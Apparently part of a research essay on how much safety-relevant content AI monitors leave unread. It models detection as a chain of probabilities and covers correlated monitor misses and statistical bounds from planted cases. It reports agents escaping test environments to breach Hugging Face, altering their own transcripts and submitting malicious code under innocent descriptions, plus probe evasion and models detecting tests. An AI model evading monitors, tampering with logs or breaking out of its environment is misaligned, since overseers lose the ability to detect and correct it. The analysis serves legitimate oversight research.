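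The probe is also practical to run, reducing the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and one additional GPU. Training can be more expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training Google's probes directly on long inputs cost over ten times as much as training them on shorter ones.

Reflection AI's language-model judge left passages unlabeled when it couldn't classify them as harmful or harmless, so the 93.1% excludes many of the cases where security work and attacks are hardest to tell apart. The 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a monitor that runs on all traffic. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 93% of those sessions, about 98% of its flags would be false. The real share of false flags should be lower, because Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless sessions to set the threshold.

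## Estimating the safety-relevant share that stays unread

The *unread share* is the part of safety-relevant content that no running monitor reports. Detection rates from planted cases apply only while a monitor is running, and only to the kinds of content that someone planted. An estimate of the unread share also has to account for sessions with no monitor and kinds of content nobody has tested, since ordinary use includes both.

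### A chain of four probabilities

Suppose a model recognizes the open password file as bait and leaves it alone for that reason. A monitor reports this suspicion only if four conditions hold:

1. The monitor is running on the relevant tokens and layers.
2. The suspicion is active there.
3. The readout can express it.
4. The monitor flags it at a false-alarm rate the team tolerates.

The probability of a report is the product

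P(running) × P(active) × P(expressible) × P(flagged),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In an illustrative example, the monitor always runs, and the other three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The product is

1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50,

so about half of the cases go unread, though no single link looks alarming.

Teams rarely know the inputs this well. Inputs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 give an unread share of 76%, while inputs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9 give 27%. A team should report a range like this along with the middle estimate.

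A test on planted cases usually measures the last three links together. If a monitor catches half of the cases, the team should multiply that half only by the share of sessions in which the monitor runs, because also multiplying by 0.7 would count the same misses twice. Separate estimates still help find the cause of a miss. If a strong probe detects the suspicion at a layer but an activation oracle's output for the same layer never includes it, the oracle fails at the third link. If the monitor's score rises but stays below the threshold, the fourth link fails.

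The fourth probability depends on how many false alarms the team can investigate. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tests monitors that read transcripts, using a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. Suppose the example monitor's 0.8 applies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its scores follow bell curves of equal spread. Allowing 5% would reduce the unread share from 50% to 41%, while a limit of 0.1% would raise it to 67%. Because the share varies this much, an estimate of it is incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

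### Unread and unreadable

Content is *unreadable* if no available readout could report it, even when the readout is running. Content can also go unread because nobody ran a monitor. Suppose the monitor above runs in only 40 of 100 sessions that contain the suspicion. It reports about 20 cases and leaves 80 unread. In 60 of these no monitor ran, in 4 the suspicion was inactive where the monitor reads, in 11 the readout could not express it, and in 5 it fell below the threshold. A better readout could recover only the 11, whereas running the existing one in all 100 sessions would recover about 30.

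In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running at the time. METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board as evidence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations during the incident or afterward.

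The first link was therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero regardless of the other three. The incident provides no evidence either way about whether the model's plans were readable, and Henry acknowledges that tools for long agent sessions are still young.

In principle, OpenAI could still find out by recomputing the activations from the transcripts. It has encrypted the main model and closed it to its researchers, but the weights may still exist. However, the agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Recomputing from an altered transcript would give the activations for the altered text, which may differ from what the model computed during the incident. A live monitor or a protected copy of the original tokens avoids this problem.

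Evidence in text can also go unread, even when a model analyzes the text. According to comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR had to rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to analyze the transcripts, at a cost of about $400,000 at public prices. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. This was a failure at the fourth link, because the evidence was in the text.

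Anthropic had a different problem when it searched for incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, because its first scan didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which Claude also had internet access. The omitted set contained a fourth incident, which the scan couldn't have found however good its reader was. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simpler initial scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review.

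### Several chances in one episode

A monitor often has more than one chance to detect something. If it reads half the cases at each chance and its misses are independent, two chances reduce the unread share to a quarter and ten reduce it to about 0.1%. But some causes of a miss persist. If an oracle has no way to express a suspicion at one token, it probably has none at the next token either.

Suppose the third link in the example, with its probability of 0.7, is settled once for the whole episode, while the second and fourth links are settled anew at each chance. After k chances, the unread share is

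0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)^k.

| Chances | Unread if all misses are independent | Unread if the third link is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

No number of chances brings the last column below 30%.

Misses on neighboring tokens are likely to be correlated because the readout misses the same kinds of information at each token. The activations are also similar, since attention brings much of the same earlier information into both. A session of 1,000 tokens therefore doesn't give a monitor 1,000 independent chances to detect the content. A team should count the sessions with planted content in which the monitor missed it at every token, rather than calculate a session's miss rate from the rate per token.

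More chances also mean more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently, it will flag 63% of harmless sessions that are 1,000 tokens long, so the threshold should be set on whole sessions.

Repeated chances to detect harmful actions are central to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July of that year. The report claims that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most reversible threats arising in its internal use of models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* restates the argument: a model that takes harmful actions will probably try several times, many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic will probably detect at least one and can then respond.

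Detecting at least one attempt is much easier than reading most of them. With the example monitor and ten independent attempts, the chance of detecting at least one is 99.9%, though the monitor still reads only half of them. If the third link has the same outcome in all ten, the chance is only 70%. The 70% figure is probably more accurate for a model that keeps pursuing one plan, since its attempts would involve much the same thoughts.

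The argument also depends on someone having time to respond. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that require a model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less against harm from a single action. If that action is irreversible, the relevant figure is the share that stays unread when monitors have only one chance to detect it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the 2026 argument. The reviewers worked only from the report, describe their review as relatively lightweight, and did not independently measure any link in the argument.

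### A second monitor

Adding a second monitor that is as good as the first cuts the unread share from a half to a quarter if their misses are independent. If the two miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing. For two monitors that each miss a share u of cases, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

u² + ρu(1 − u).

With u = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, that is 40%, so the second monitor recovers only ten percentage points.

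Tracing the correlation to particular links shows how to reduce it. In the next table, each monitor's three links succeed with illustrative probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and a shared link succeeds or fails for both monitors at once.

| Links the two monitors share | Unread by both |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Whether the content is active where they read | 27% |
| Activity, and whether the readout can express the content | 40% |
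| All three | 50% |

Two probes trained on the same examples may miss mostly the same cases, even if they read different layers. A probe paired with a text monitor or a natural language autoencoder is more likely to catch different cases. If each monitor is strong where the other is weak, fewer cases can get past both than if their misses were independent. Measuring the overlap requires running both monitors on the same planted cases, because their separate scores don't determine it. If each misses 50 of 100, the number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

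The 25% estimate is also slightly too low for a team that can investigate only a fixed number of alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, the two together wrongly flag up to 2%. To stay within 1%, the team could set each monitor to wrongly flag only 0.5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the fourth probability would then fall from 0.80 to 0.72, and the two monitors would leave 30% unread rather than 25%.

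Concealment could make monitors miss the same cases, including those that matter most. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero, though it required either access to the probe or control over the model's training. If a model learned to represent a plan only in forms that linear probes can't read, several such probes would fail together, even if their misses had looked independent on models that weren't hiding anything.

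### What no misses in 60 cases can establish

Suppose a monitor catches all 60 planted cases. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor that misses one case in 50 will often get through 60 without a miss. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)^60. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

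If a monitor misses none of the test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. With 60 cases, a single miss raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The bound assumes independent cases, but many test sets consist of variations on a few situations. METR's early evaluations of monitors used six main tasks. Ten runs of each would give 60 runs, but if a monitor gets the same result on every run of a task, they amount to only six independent cases. After six successes, the miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Adding new situations therefore tightens the bound more than repeating old ones.

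Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts again found all four known incidents, and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but even if the four were a random sample, a search that misses 53% of such incidents would find all four 5% of the time. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic knew of them from earlier searches.

An absence of alerts establishes even less. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months without a single alert at the highest severity level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming. If the monitor catches half of such cases, there could still have been up to about 6 at 95% confidence. If it catches 1%, there could have been up to about 300, and if it can't detect scheming at all, the lack of alerts sets no limit. Researchers have to measure the detection rate with planted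 cases because they can't calculate it from monitoring logs.

The same gap affects Anthropic's risk argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says its central claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Several other claims rely on the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that it is rare. That inference is valid to the extent that monitors would have detected the misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

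### Content of unknown kinds

The bound from 60 cases covers only content like that in the test. Let w be the share of safety-relevant cases that belong to tested kinds. The overall unread share is then

U = w × U(tested) + (1 − w) × U(untested).

If 80% of cases belong to tested kinds and the miss rate for those is at most 5%, the unread share could be as high as 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, because monitors might miss every case of an untested kind. If only half of the cases belong to tested kinds, it could be as high as 52.5%. Uncertainty about the share of cases that belong to tested kinds soon matters more than the number of planted cases.

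Nobody knows w. The methods ecologists use to estimate unseen species can't estimate it, because they count only contents that the reader can express. A team can learn more about U(untested) by leaving one kind of content out when it builds its monitors, testing them on that kind, and repeating this for each kind on its list. Suppose the miss rates for five left-out kinds are 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their average, 56%, is a better guess for a new kind than the miss rate for kinds the monitors were built on. Even if new kinds resembled a random draw from the same source, the next one would have a one-in-six chance of a higher miss rate than all five. The team would need to test 19 kinds to reduce that chance to one in 20.

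Dangerous new kinds are unlikely to be a random draw, because lists tend to contain the kinds that people can easily imagine and produce. For example, a commenter on a post by Neel Nanda describes a model that takes away people's freedom because it believes this is good for them. Such a model may have no hostile thought for a monitor to find. Having a second group plant the content without telling the monitoring team what it is also helps. Even then, it is best to report two ranges, one for tested kinds and a wider one that allows U(untested) to reach 100%. The wider range shows how much the estimate depends on w.

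### Three judgements about the unread part

Researchers who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the inputs. Some think most of what matters is readable, because flexible reasoning has to use representations that a model could report. Henry argues that a model can't act on a concept, or avoid it, without first representing it, and that a representation can at least sometimes be read. The experiments in which swapping J-space directions redirected a model's reasoning support this view for multi-step problems.

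Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into a misaligned action. The model never took the action, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions they thought represented this suspicion. One direction was the difference between the activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and those for a sentence announcing a real one. With steering, the model voiced its suspicion less often and took the misaligned action 0–5% of the time in most settings and up to 8–9% in some. Steering along random directions had neither effect. The suspicion was therefore accessible through simple directions and influenced behavior. But the model had also written about it, so the experiment doesn't show that suspicions the model doesn't write down are as easy to find.

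People who hold this view are fairly confident about the second and third links. They have doubts about the first because sometimes nobody looks, as in the Hugging Face incident. Their confidence is more justified for plans a model has to work out than for habits training has made automatic.

Others think that the unread part is large and that nobody can bound its size from inside the model. Their best reason is that it's hard to show nothing was missed, since planted cases can't represent content that no method detects. They doubt the third link most, and doubt that anyone can estimate it for content that every known readout misses.

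A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that explanations so far account for no more than about 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. Even understanding 99.9% might not be enough, because many parts that each make sense could combine in ways nobody foresaw. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

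Planted test cases bound the miss rate for content like them, but the unread part can't be bounded for kinds of content that haven't been tested. It is unclear whether the unread part is large, since there is too little evidence for either a low or a high estimate.

Nanda concludes instead that complete coverage is the wrong aim. He thinks it is inconsistent to fault behavioral tests for missing deception while assuming that interpretability can be made reliable. He thinks neither is likely to give something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from a superintelligent system. He recommends that developers combine imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Besides reading activations, they could ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, or edit its chain of thought so that it believes it has ruled out a test. Each method makes deception riskier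 for the model, even if none guarantees detection. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues add that the useful results so far came from highly incomplete understanding, and that nobody knows what reconstruction error would be low enough for a given purpose.

Nanda expects some failure at every link, but he is especially skeptical of the fourth link under new conditions. He wrote that he would be shocked if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models. In 2025 he also considered chain-of-thought monitoring a better first choice than interpretability for early transformative systems. Written reasoning has since become harder to monitor, which weakens that ranking, but the argument for combining methods doesn't depend on it.

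*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by practical results favors whatever beats simple baselines, whether or not it improves understanding. It also warns that a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal state in words, can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats those descriptions as findings, but less serious for a team that uses them as reasons to investigate and counts the false alarms.

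A greater weakness of Nanda's approach is that it helps less when the monitors miss the same cases. If ten monitors all lack a way to express the same 30% of cases, together they can never read more than 70%, and the same limit applies to one monitor given ten chances. A team that assumed the misses were independent would badly overestimate how much its monitors can read.
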